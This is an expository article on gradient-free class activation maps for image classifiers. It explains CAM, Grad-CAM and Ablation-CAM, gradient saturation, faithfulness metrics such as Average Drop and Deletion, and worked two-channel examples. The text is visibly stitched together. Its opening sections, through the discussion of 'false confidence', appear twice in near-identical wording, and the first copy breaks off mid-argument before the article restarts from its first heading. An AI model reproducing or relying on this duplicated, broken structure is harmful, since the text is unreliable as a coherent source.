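# Gradient-free class activation maps: Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM

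## Class activation maps and the objections to gradient weights

Class activation mapping is a family of techniques that use a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts a neural network relied on when it scored the image for a class such as "dog" or "bicycle". The techniques were first developed for convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, layer after layer, and classify it by the patterns the filters detect. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method, usually called CAM. Its most widely used successor, Grad-CAM, followed within a year. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods, excluding studies that only apply them.

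All the methods discussed here build a heatmap by taking a weighted sum of feature maps from inside the network. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients of the class score. Around 2020, several researchers proposed methods that don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM measures how the score changes when a feature map is removed, Score-CAM measures how the network scores the image when a feature map is used to mask it, and Eigen-CAM uses only the activations, without a class score. The arguments for Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM rest largely on their proponents' objections to gradients.

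### Channels, the target layer and the common formula

A convolutional layer outputs one two-dimensional grid of numbers per filter. Each filter's output is called a channel, and its grid is the channel's feature map, written A_k for channel k. Each number in the grid, called an activation, measures how strongly the filter responded at one place in the image. Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern, so its feature map would show where that pattern occurs. In the networks they modified, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, with grids of about 14 by 14 cells. Each cell therefore represents a patch of the image, and the heatmap must be enlarged to fit over the image.

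The target layer is the one whose feature maps go into the heatmap. It is usually the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) favor in *Grad-CAM* because deeper layers capture higher-level content such as object parts, while any fully connected layers that follow lose information about position. When they drew maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16, localization got steadily worse toward the shallower layers.

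The classifier head is everything after the target layer. It turns the feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax or sigmoid function may then turn the logits into probabilities. The target class is the one whose score the heatmap is meant to explain, and it need not be the class the network predicts.

With these terms the common formula is short:

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

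Here α_k is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies every cell of A_k, and ReLU replaces negative values in the sum with zero. According to Eshghi and colleagues, most papers in the field differ in how they estimate α_k, where in the network they take A_k from, and how they evaluate the resulting map.

The original formula of Zhou and colleagues had no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only the features that raise the target class's score, and they suspected that negative cells mostly belong to other classes in the picture. To test it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they drew a box around the hottest region of each map and compared it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps find objects, but the test did not measure whether the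 trimmed map is closer to what the network used.

### Two ways of setting the weight

CAM applies to networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean m_k, and then a single linear layer, which computes the logit of the target class as

y = Σ_k w_k · m_k

where w_k is the classifier weight that training has attached to channel k for that class. CAM uses this number as the channel weight, so α_k = w_k. The choice is more than a heuristic. Each m_k is an average over the Z cells of the grid, and we can swap the order of summing, over channels first and cells afterwards. The logit then equals the average of Σ_k w_k · A_k over all cells. Before the ReLU, and leaving aside any constant (bias) term, the map splits the score exactly among the places in the image.

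Many networks do not end in pooling and a single linear layer, as CAM requires. To apply CAM to VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with these and retrain it, which raised the share of misclassified images from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. For AlexNet the share rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9 percent.

Grad-CAM avoids the surgery. It needs one forward pass, in which the network runs from input to output, and a partial backward pass, which computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every activation in the target layer. The channel weight is the average of those derivatives over the grid:

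α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Grad-CAM works with any network that has a differentiable score, including networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues take the score y before the softmax. They also prove that CAM is a special case of their method. If average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, raising any cell of A_k by one unit raises m_k by 1/Z and the logit by w_k/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every cell, and so is its average, which is the Grad-CAM weight. The Grad-CAM weights are the CAM weights divided by the constant Z, which disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

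A very small network makes this concrete. Suppose the target layer has two channels with grids of two by two cells, written here with a semicolon between the rows:

A_1 = [8, 4; 0, 0], with mean m_1 = 3

A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 4], with mean m_2 = 1

Channel 1 responds along the top of the image and channel 2 only at the lower right. The table gives the Grad-CAM calculation for two heads, one linear and one whose score cannot rise above 3.

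| | Linear head: y = m_1 + 5·m_2 | Capped head: y = min(m_1 + m_2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 + 5 = 8 | min(4, 3) = 3 |
| Weight of channel 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of channel 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | [2, 1; 0, 5] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |

With the linear head, the Grad-CAM map peaks at the lower right. CAM would give [8, 4; 0, 20], which is four times as large in every cell and looks the same after rescaling. The cells of the Grad-CAM map sum to 8, the score.

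With the capped head, the map is blank. The two means sum to 4, which is above the cap, so a small change in any activation doesn't change the score and every derivative is zero. Yet the network does depend on channel 1, since setting that channel to zero would lower the score from 3 to 1. This is gradient saturation, in which a feature matters to the score but the gradient is at or near zero because the score has stopped responding to small changes. Weaker activations would give a better map. If all the activations are halved, the means sum to 2, which is below the cap, so each channel gets a weight of 0.25 and the map becomes [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5].

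### The objections

Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weight as a partial linearization of the network beyond the target layer. The weight is the slope of the score at one point, and it may be a poor guide to how the score changes further away. Critics in 2019 and 2020 started from this limitation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Score-CAM* that gradients tend to vanish, either in the flat stretches of a sigmoid or where a ReLU outputs zero. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) also present *Ablation-CAM* as a response to criticism of gradient-based maps. Their supplement shows five photographs that drive VGG-16's output for the target class into saturation. Four contain objects of two classes, such as a person and a bottle, and Grad-CAM's map for one class also highlights regions that belong to the other. The fifth shows sheep, and Desai and Ramaswamy judge its map to be of poor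 quality. These examples show that the problem occurs in a real network, but they are little guide to how often, because Desai and Ramaswamy chose them to illustrate it.

Wang and colleagues also object that gradients with respect to the input or an internal layer can look noisy. Their example is the plain saliency map, which colours each pixel by the derivative of the score at that pixel. The objection seems weaker against Grad-CAM, which averages the derivatives over a whole grid before using them. Averaging should cancel much of the noise across cells, although a weight based on noisy derivatives can still be inaccurate.

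Wang and colleagues' most distinctive objection is what they call false confidence. They reason that if one channel has a higher weight than another, the image region behind it should matter at least as much to the target class. To check this, they picked channels at random, enlarged each feature map to the size of the image, kept only the part of the image that the map highlights, and recorded how far the target score rose above its value for an empty baseline. In their example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the channel with the highest weight, which covers the head in the picture, raised the score the least. They suggest that averaging the gradients, together with vanishing gradients, may be the cause.

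I do not think the example carries as much as it appears to, however, and the two-channel network shows why.

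## Class activation maps and the objections to gradient weights

Class activation mapping methods produce a heatmap over an image, showing which parts a neural network relied on when it scored the image for a class such as "dog" or "bicycle". They were first developed for convolutional neural networks, which classify an image using successive layers of small learned filters that slide across their input. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method, CAM, and its best-known successor, Grad-CAM, followed within a year. A later review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), covers 57 papers that propose or analyse such a method, excluding studies that only apply one.

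CAM, Grad-CAM and related methods build a heatmap as a weighted sum of the network's feature maps. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients of the class score. Around 2020, several researchers proposed methods that don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM measures how the class score changes when a feature map is removed, Score-CAM measures how the network scores the image when a feature map is used to mask it, and Eigen-CAM uses only the activations, without a class score. Proponents of Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM argued for them largely on the basis of problems they saw with gradients.

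### Channels, the target layer and the common formula

A convolutional layer outputs one two-dimensional grid of numbers per filter. Each filter's output is called a channel, and its grid is the channel's feature map, written A_k for channel k. Each number in the grid, called an activation, measures how strongly the filter responded at one place in the image. Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern, so its feature map would show where that pattern occurs. In the networks they modified, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, with grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell therefore corresponds to a patch of the image, and the heatmap must be enlarged to fit over it.

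The target layer is the layer whose feature maps go into the heatmap, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain this choice in *Grad-CAM* by noting that deeper layers capture higher-level content such as object parts, while the fully connected layers that may follow lose information about position. When they drew maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two standard image classifiers, the localization looked progressively worse toward the shallower layers.

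The classifier head is everything after the target layer. It turns the feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax or sigmoid function may then turn the logits into probabilities. The target class is the class whose score the heatmap should explain, and it may differ from the class the network predicts.

With these terms the common formula is short:

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

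Here α_k is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies every cell of A_k, and ReLU replaces negative values in the sum with zero. According to Eshghi and colleagues, most papers in the field differ in how they estimate α_k, where in the network they take A_k from, and how they evaluate the resulting map.

The original formula of Zhou and colleagues had no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only the features that raise the target class's score, and they suspected that negative cells mostly belong to other classes in the picture. They tested its effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the hottest region of each map and comparing it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, but it doesn't show whether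 the map with the ReLU is closer to what the network used.

### Two ways of setting the weight

CAM applies to networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean m_k, and then a single linear layer, which computes the logit of the target class as

y = Σ_k w_k · m_k

where w_k is the classifier weight that training has attached to channel k for that class. CAM uses this number as the channel weight, so α_k = w_k. The choice is more than a heuristic. Each m_k is an average over the Z cells of the grid, and summing over channels first and cells afterwards does not change the total. The logit therefore equals the average of Σ_k w_k · A_k over all cells. Before the ReLU, and leaving aside any constant (bias) term, the map splits the score exactly among the places in the image.

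Many networks do not end this way. To apply CAM to VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and one linear layer, then retrain it. Its classification error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9 percent.

Grad-CAM avoids the surgery. It needs one forward pass, in which the network runs from input to output, and a partial backward pass, which computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every activation in the target layer. The channel weight is the average of those derivatives over the grid:

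α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Grad-CAM works with any network that has a differentiable score, including networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues take the score y before the softmax. They also prove that CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. If average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, then raising any cell of A_k by one unit raises m_k by 1/Z and the logit by w_k/Z. This gradient is the same in all Z cells, so its average is also w_k/Z. The Grad-CAM weights are thus the CAM weights divided by a constant, which disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

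A very small network makes this concrete. Suppose the target layer has two channels with grids of two by two cells, written here with a semicolon between the rows:

A_1 = [8, 4; 0, 0], with mean m_1 = 3

A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 4], with mean m_2 = 1

Channel 1 responds along the top of the image and channel 2 only at the lower right. The table gives the Grad-CAM calculation for two heads, one linear and one whose score is capped at 3.

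| | Linear head: y = m_1 + 5·m_2 | Capped head: y = min(m_1 + m_2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 + 5 = 8 | min(4, 3) = 3 |
| Weight of channel 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of channel 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | [2, 1; 0, 5] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |

With the linear head, the Grad-CAM map peaks at the lower right, and its cells add up to 8, which is the score. CAM would give [8, 4; 0, 20], which is four times as large in every cell and looks the same after rescaling.

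With the capped head, the map is blank. The two means sum to 4, which is above the cap, so a small change in any activation does not change the score, and every derivative is zero. But the network does depend on channel 1, because setting that channel to zero would lower the score from 3 to 1. This is gradient saturation, in which a feature matters to the score but its gradient is at or near zero because the score no longer responds to small changes. Weaker activations would give a better map. If all the activations were halved, the means would sum to 2, which is below the cap, each channel would get a weight of 0.25, and the map would be [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5].

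### The objections

Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weight as a partial linearization of the network beyond the target layer. The weight is the slope of the score at one point, so it can be a poor guide to how the score changes further away. Critics in 2019 and 2020 started from this limitation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Score-CAM* that gradients tend to vanish where a sigmoid is flat or a ReLU outputs zero. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) also present *Ablation-CAM* as a response to criticism of gradient-based maps. Their supplement shows five photographs that drive VGG-16's output for the target class into saturation. Four of them contain objects of two classes, such as a person and a bottle, and in these Grad-CAM's map for one class also highlights regions that belong to the other. The photographs show that the problem occurs in a real network, but not how often,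 because Desai and Ramaswamy chose them to illustrate it.

Wang and colleagues also object that gradients with respect to the input or an internal layer can look noisy. Their example is the plain saliency map, which colours each pixel by the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The objection seems weaker against Grad-CAM, which averages the derivatives over a whole grid before using them. Averaging should cancel much of the scatter from cell to cell, although a weight based on noisy derivatives can still be inaccurate.

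Wang and colleagues' most distinctive objection is to what they call false confidence. They reason that if one channel has a higher weight than another, the image region that the first channel highlights should matter at least as much to the target class. To check this, they picked channels at random, enlarged each feature map to the size of the image, kept only the part of the image that the map highlights, and recorded how much the target score rose. In their example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight, which covers the head in the picture, raised the score the least. They suggest that averaging the gradients, together with vanishing gradients, may be the cause.

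The example is weaker evidence than it appears, and not only because it concerns a single image. A gradient weight is the change in score per unit of activation, and the formula then multiplies it by the activations. If the 5 in the linear head is changed to a 2, then y = m_1 + 2·m_2 = 5. Channel 2 now has twice the weight of channel 1 (0.5 against 0.25), but it supplies only 2 of the 5 points while channel 1 supplies 3. By the reasoning of Wang and colleagues, this would count as false confidence. Yet the map, [2, 1; 0, 2], divides the score correctly, with 3 points in the top row and 2 at the lower right. A mismatch between the order of the weights and the order of the effects therefore doesn't prove that the heatmap is wrong. In a saturated network the mismatch may well reflect a real error, but the three numbers alone are not enough to tell the two situations apart.

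An older objection is that Grad-CAM's weights depend on how much area a pattern covers. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) imagine three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. They assume that the derivative is 1 wherever the pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the derivatives gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so parts of the object that cover few cells fade from the heatmap. They also report that Grad-CAM does badly when an image contains several objects of the same class. Their method still uses gradients, but it takes a weighted average of the positive derivatives, which gives all three maps in the example a weight of 1. The problem with area arises only when derivatives differ from cell to cell. Under global average pooling and a linear layer, the derivative is the same in every cell of a map, active or not, so the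 pattern's area does not affect the weight.

Another objection is practical. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, points out that gradient methods need a model in trainable form, which limits their use once developers have exported the model to a deployment format such as ONNX or OpenVINO. This objection applies regardless of the quality of the maps.

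### When a gradient can saturate

Whether saturation is a problem depends on the layers between the target layer and the output being differentiated. If these are only global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative of the logit with respect to each cell is w_k/Z for every image, so it cannot shrink as the evidence gets stronger. Networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception end this way, so the saturation objection does not apply to them when the target layer is the last convolutional layer and the gradient is taken from the logit. Choosing an earlier target layer adds convolutions and ReLUs to the path, and the derivative is then no longer guaranteed to be constant.

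VGG-16 is different because it has several fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, with ReLUs between them. The capped head in the example is a tiny network of this type. If s = m_1 + m_2, the cap min(s, 3) equals 3 − ReLU(3 − s), which is one hidden unit between two linear steps. Once s exceeds 3, the hidden unit outputs zero and passes no gradient back.

A real head has thousands of hidden units, which are unlikely to all saturate at once, so completely blank maps should be rare. Partial saturation is more likely and harder to notice. For example, in the head y = min(m_1, 2) + m_2, only channel 1's contribution is capped. The score is 2 + 1 = 3. Channel 1 gets a weight of zero and channel 2 a weight of 0.25, so the map is [0, 0; 0, 1]. A viewer would see an ordinary heatmap with a clear peak at the lower right, and no sign that the top row contributed two of the three points.

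Saturation can also occur at the output, if one differentiates the probability instead of the logit. In the linear head the logit is 8, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.9997. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.0003, so both channel weights shrink by a factor of roughly 3,000. Because they shrink by the same factor, rescaling the heatmap restores the original picture. The map goes blank only when the probability rounds to exactly 1, which happens at a logit of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic.

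Softmax causes a bigger problem because it makes the target's probability depend on the other classes. Suppose a rival class has the logit 2·m_1 + m_2 = 7. The target's probability p is then 0.73, and the derivative of p is p·(1 − p) times the difference between the two logits' derivatives. The factor p·(1 − p) goes to zero as the network becomes certain, so the gradient saturates again. But the difference affects the weights even when the network is unsure. Channel 1 gets a weight of about −0.05 and channel 2 about 0.20, and the ReLU sets the whole top row to zero, although channel 1 adds 3 points to the target's own logit. The map now shows what favors the target over the rival, instead of what supports the target.

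Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the logit, which avoids both effects. Wang and colleagues instead describe Grad-CAM with the class probability as the score. Their remarks on the sigmoid therefore apply to a variant that Selvaraju and colleagues did not propose, but their remarks on ReLUs apply to the original whenever the classification head has hidden layers.

### Measuring faithfulness

Deciding whether other weights do better requires a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap reflects what the network used rather than what a person thinks it should use. *RISE* (2018) argues that people cannot judge faithfulness because they do not know the network's reasons. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) describes the ideal map as the minimum set of pixels relevant to the output. Comparisons mostly use four scores, all computed by altering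 the image according to the heatmap and measuring how the network's confidence in the target class changes.

Average Drop, which comes from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is the mean percentage of confidence lost when the network sees the image masked by its heatmap. Let Y_i be the confidence for image i in full and O_i the confidence for the masked version. Over N images,

Average Drop = (100/N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

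and lower is better. If the network gives an image a confidence of 0.80 and the masked version 0.60, the drop for this image is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80, or 25 percent. If the masked version gets 0.90, the drop counts as zero, and the gain does not offset losses on other images.

Average Increase, from the same paper (where it is called increase in confidence), counts those gains. It is the percentage of images for which O_i exceeds Y_i, and higher is better. The size of the gain doesn't matter, so an image whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.81 counts as much as one whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.90.

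Wang and colleagues blank out half of the pixels, while Desai and Ramaswamy keep the top 20, 30 or 50 percent. On ResNet-50, with the top 20 percent kept, Desai and Ramaswamy found an Average Drop of 31.01 percent for Ablation-CAM, which weights a channel by the effect of removing it, and 31.70 percent for Grad-CAM. They had expected the two to be nearly equal, because ResNet-50 has no fully connected layers ahead of its classifier. On VGG-16, with the top 30 percent kept, the figures were 38.85 and 43.36 percent. The gap is larger on VGG-16, whose architecture allows gradients to saturate, as the saturation objection would predict. However, two networks are a small sample, and other differences between them could contribute.

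Deletion, introduced in *RISE*, removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and plots the confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly, so a lower score is better. For example, if the confidence runs 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed, the area is about 0.19. If a worse ranking gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.45.

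Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better because the important pixels should restore the confidence early. For both scores, Wang and colleagues change 1 percent of the image at each step and set the affected pixels to zero or one. They acknowledge that each way of removing a pixel has pros and cons. Pham reports that all four scores can be manipulated.

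## Ablation-CAM: weighting a channel by the effect of removing it

Ablation-CAM measures a channel's importance by removing it instead of using the gradient of the target class's score. It sets the channel's feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records how far the score falls. The term "ablation" comes from surgery and neuroscience, where it means removing tissue, sometimes to learn what the tissue does.

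### Computing the weights

Desai and Ramaswamy start with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the logit y of the target class and the feature maps of the target layer. They then pick one channel k, replace every activation in A_k with zero, leave the other channels as they were, and run the classifier head again to get a new logit, y_k. The channel weight is the fall in the logit as a fraction of the original logit:

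α_k = (y − y_k) / y

Ablation-CAM repeats this for every channel and puts the weights into the common formula, L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k ). A weight of 0.1 means that removing the channel lowers the class score by 10%. If removing a channel raises a positive score, the weight is negative and the channel counts as evidence against the class. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the method's advantage is that it measures each channel's marginal contribution directly, and its drawback is that every channel requires an extra run.

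The formula began as a slope. Desai and Ramaswamy treat the score as a function of the feature map A_k, compare its value at the actual map with its value at an all-zero map, and divide the difference by the distance between the two:

slope = (y − y_k) / ‖A_k‖

Here ‖A_k‖ is the norm, a single number measuring the feature map's overall size. A gradient is the slope over a vanishingly small step, while this slope covers the whole distance from zero to the actual activations, so it can be nonzero for a channel whose gradient is zero. Desai and Ramaswamy then drop the norm and divide by y instead. This changes the weight from an amount of score per unit of activation, like a Grad-CAM weight, to a share of the score.

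Both formulas use the logit as the score, a choice that matters a good deal for a removal method. In the linear head of the two-channel network, y = m_1 + 5·m_2, the logit is 8. Removing channel 1 lowers it by 3, to 5, and removing channel 2 lowers it by 5, to 3. A sigmoid turns the three logits into probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9933 and 0.9526, so the falls become 0.006 and 0.047. Channel 2 now appears more than seven times as important as channel 1, although its effect on the logit is less than twice as large. A softmax probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Removing a channel that supports another class would therefore raise the target's probability even if the target's logit stayed the same, and the channel would get a negative weight.

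Replacing the channel with zeros is also a choice, and a natural one after a ReLU, where zero means the filter found nothing. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, defend it because a feature map of zeros also adds nothing to the heatmap. But a trained network may rarely see an image in which one channel is zero while the channels that usually accompany it are active. In that case y_k is partly a response to an unfamiliar input, and the fall in the score may overstate or understate the channel's contribution.

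### The two-channel network again

The feature maps are again A_1 = [8, 4; 0, 0], with mean 3, and A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 4], with mean 1. Both heads are also the ones used for Grad-CAM.

| | Linear head: y = m_1 + 5·m_2 | Capped head: y = min(m_1 + m_2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score y | 8 | 3 |
| Score without channel 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Score without channel 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight of channel 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Weight of channel 2 | 5/8 | 0 |
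| Ablation-CAM map | [3, 1.5; 0, 2.5] | [5.33, 2.67; 0, 0] |

With the capped head, Grad-CAM's map was blank because every gradient was zero. Ablation-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 2/3, since the score drops from 3 to 1 without it, and its map peaks at the upper left. Channel 2 gets a weight of zero because channel 1 alone is enough to reach the cap.

With the linear head, where gradients work perfectly, Ablation-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM. CAM and Grad-CAM both put the peak at the lower right, where channel 2 supplies 5 of the 8 points, whereas Ablation-CAM puts it at the upper left. Ablation-CAM correctly gives channel 2 the larger weight, 5/8 against 3/8, but the top row holds 4.5 of the 7 units in the map, or 64 percent, although it supplies only 3 of the 8 points.

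The reason is that activation enters the map twice. For any head that consists of average pooling and one linear layer, removing channel k lowers the logit by w_k · m_k, so the weight is

α_k = w_k · m_k / y

The common formula then multiplies this weight by A_k, so the size of the activation, m_k, counts twice. Channel k therefore adds a total of Z · w_k · m_k² / y to the map over the Z cells of the grid, which favors strongly active channels over weakly active ones. In the example, the two channels contribute to the score in a ratio of 3 to 5 but to the map in a ratio of 9 to 5.

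Dividing each fall in the score by the channel's summed activation fixes this, because it shares the fall among the channel's cells in proportion to their activation. Channel 1 then gets a weight of 3/12 = 0.25 and channel 2 gets 5/4 = 1.25, which restores CAM's ratio of 1 to 5 and reproduces the Grad-CAM map, [2, 1; 0, 5]. On the capped head, only one channel has a weight above zero, so the division changes only the map's scale and ablation keeps its advantage under saturation.

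This division also has a formal justification. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, propose two axioms for class activation maps. The axiom they call sensitivity requires that the fall in the score on removing a channel equal the sum of the cells which that channel adds to the map:

y − y_k = α_k · Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Solving for α_k gives the fall in the class score divided by the summed activation. Their other axiom, conservation, requires the cells of the whole map to add up to the class score. Ablation-CAM's published weight satisfies neither axiom on the linear head. Desai and Ramaswamy started from a slope that would have satisfied both if they had kept it and used the sum of the activations as the norm. With the more common Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares, the weights would be in a ratio of about 1 to 3.7. This is not exact, but the map would still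 peak at the lower right.

The derivation also does not guarantee the near-equality of Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM that Desai and Ramaswamy expected on ResNet-50. In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the Grad-CAM weight is w_k/Z and the Ablation-CAM weight is w_k · m_k / y. The two maps therefore agree in general only if all the channels that matter have similar mean activations.

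### Channels that can replace each other

Removing one channel at a time fails when another channel can make up for the loss. Suppose that channel 2 is stronger, with A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 12] and a mean of 3. The means now sum to 6, and the capped head again outputs 3. Removing either channel alone leaves the score at 3, so both weights are zero and the map is blank, just as it is with gradients, even though removing both channels together would take the score to zero.

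Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) conclude in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that methods which perturb one input at a time can underestimate features whose contribution has saturated. Their example is a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs exceeds 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either to zero leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. Ablation-CAM can handle saturation as long as removing a single channel brings the score back below the cap. This becomes less likely as evidence for the class accumulates beyond what the network needs.

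One way to account for redundancy is to consider every combination of removals. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a joint payoff among players by adding them one at a time, recording what each adds on joining, and averaging over all orders. In the redundant case, whichever channel comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1.5. In the original capped case, channel 1 adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if second, while channel 2 adds 1 if first and 0 if second. The Shapley values are therefore 2.5 and 0.5, which sum to the score of 3. Ablation-CAM measures drops of 2 and 0, which leaves one point of the score unassigned.

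Jung and Oh use this idea to judge Ablation-CAM. They describe its weight as one of the many differences that a Shapley value averages, the one where the channel is added after all the others. They point out that the weights do not add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every channel at zero, so they lack the property known as local accuracy. Part of this mismatch is trivial. Even with the linear head, the weights sum to 1 instead of 8 because they are divided by y, and rescaling the heatmap removes that factor. Only the missing point in the capped head reflects a real loss of information.

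They also measured how closely the shortcut matches Shapley values in a real network. For 500 random images from each of three collections, they estimated the Shapley value of every channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer from 10,000 random orders. They compared these estimates with Ablation-CAM's weights using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. The similarity was 0.972 on ImageNet. It was 0.908 on COCO and 0.888 on PASCAL VOC, two collections whose images often contain several kinds of object. Redundancy therefore seems to distort the weights as a whole only to a limited extent. If removal undervalues all the important channels by a similar factor, the cosine similarity stays high and the heatmap keeps its shape. However, the largest weights dominate the cosine similarity, so it can be high even when a few channels have wrong weights.

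Grad-CAM's similarity to the Shapley values was between 0.404 and 0.489, but this is not a fair measure of its error, because a Shapley value is an amount of score and a Grad-CAM weight is an amount of score per unit of activation. Even in the linear head, where Grad-CAM is exactly right, its weights of 0.25 and 1.25 have a similarity of only 0.94 to the Shapley values of 3 and 5. Jung and Oh multiply the Shapley values by the feature maps, so their maps count activation twice, as Ablation-CAM's do. On a head with only pooling and one linear layer, Jung and Oh's weights are proportional to Ablation-CAM's, and the maps are the same after rescaling.

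Fu and colleagues also examined interactions between channels. For a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, they split the fall in the score from removing channel k into two parts. The first is the sum over cells of gradient times activation, which can be computed in one backward pass. The remainder is the resulting change in what the other channels and the bias terms contribute. In the original capped head, the gradient part is zero and the remainder accounts for the whole fall of 2. For the top predicted class on 1,000 images, they found that the remainder was small on average in the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. The exceptions were mostly channels whose removal hardly changed the score.

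This result eases the concern about redundancy, but it also weakens the case for removing channels at all. If the remainder is small, multiplying gradients by activations predicts the effect of most removals without performing them. Saturation would then be only an occasional problem at the last layer of these networks. Fu and colleagues report that the neglected terms are large in shallow layers, so removal and gradients may differ most at an earlier target layer.

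### Negative scores

Dividing by y causes a separate problem when y is negative. Logits can be positive or negative, and in a classifier that ends in a sigmoid for each class, every class with a probability below one half has a negative logit. Anyone trying to explain why the network gave a class a low score may therefore run into this problem.

With the original feature maps and the head y = m_1 − 5·m_2, channel 1 supports the class and channel 2 counts against it. The score is 3 − 5 = −2. Without channel 1 it would be −5, so the difference y − y_1 is 3, and dividing by −2 gives channel 1 a weight of −1.5. Without channel 2 the score would be 3, so the difference is −5 and the weight is +2.5. After the ReLU the map is [0, 0; 0, 10], which marks only the region that lowered the score. Grad-CAM gives the correct map, [2, 1; 0, 0].

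Omitting the division by the score y, or dividing by its absolute value, prevents the map from reversing when the score is negative. Because the same y divides every weight, the division affects only the map's scale and sign, and rescaling removes the scale. Both changes therefore give the same picture as the published formula when the score is positive. Omitting the division also avoids the undefined weight at y = 0.

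### Tests against Grad-CAM on ImageNet

Desai and Ramaswamy compared the two methods by Average Drop on the ImageNet validation images, keeping only the pixels each map ranked highest. They kept the same number of pixels for each map, because the model's confidence tends to drop less when more of the image is visible, whatever the map's quality. They criticize earlier tests of Grad-CAM++ on these grounds.

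| Network | Hidden fully connected layers in the head | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | yes | 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 | 4.51 |
| AlexNet | yes | 30% | 77.19 | 81.32 | 4.13 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 20% | 31.01 | 31.70 | 0.69 |

Lower is better, so Ablation-CAM performs better on all three networks. Its advantage is more than four points on the two networks with hidden fully connected layers and less than one point on ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy report similar results for ResNet-50 with 30 and 50 percent of the pixels. AlexNet is therefore a second case of the large gap that the saturation objection predicts. On VGG-16, the advantage grows as the test keeps more of the image, reaching 5.83 points when half the pixels remain.

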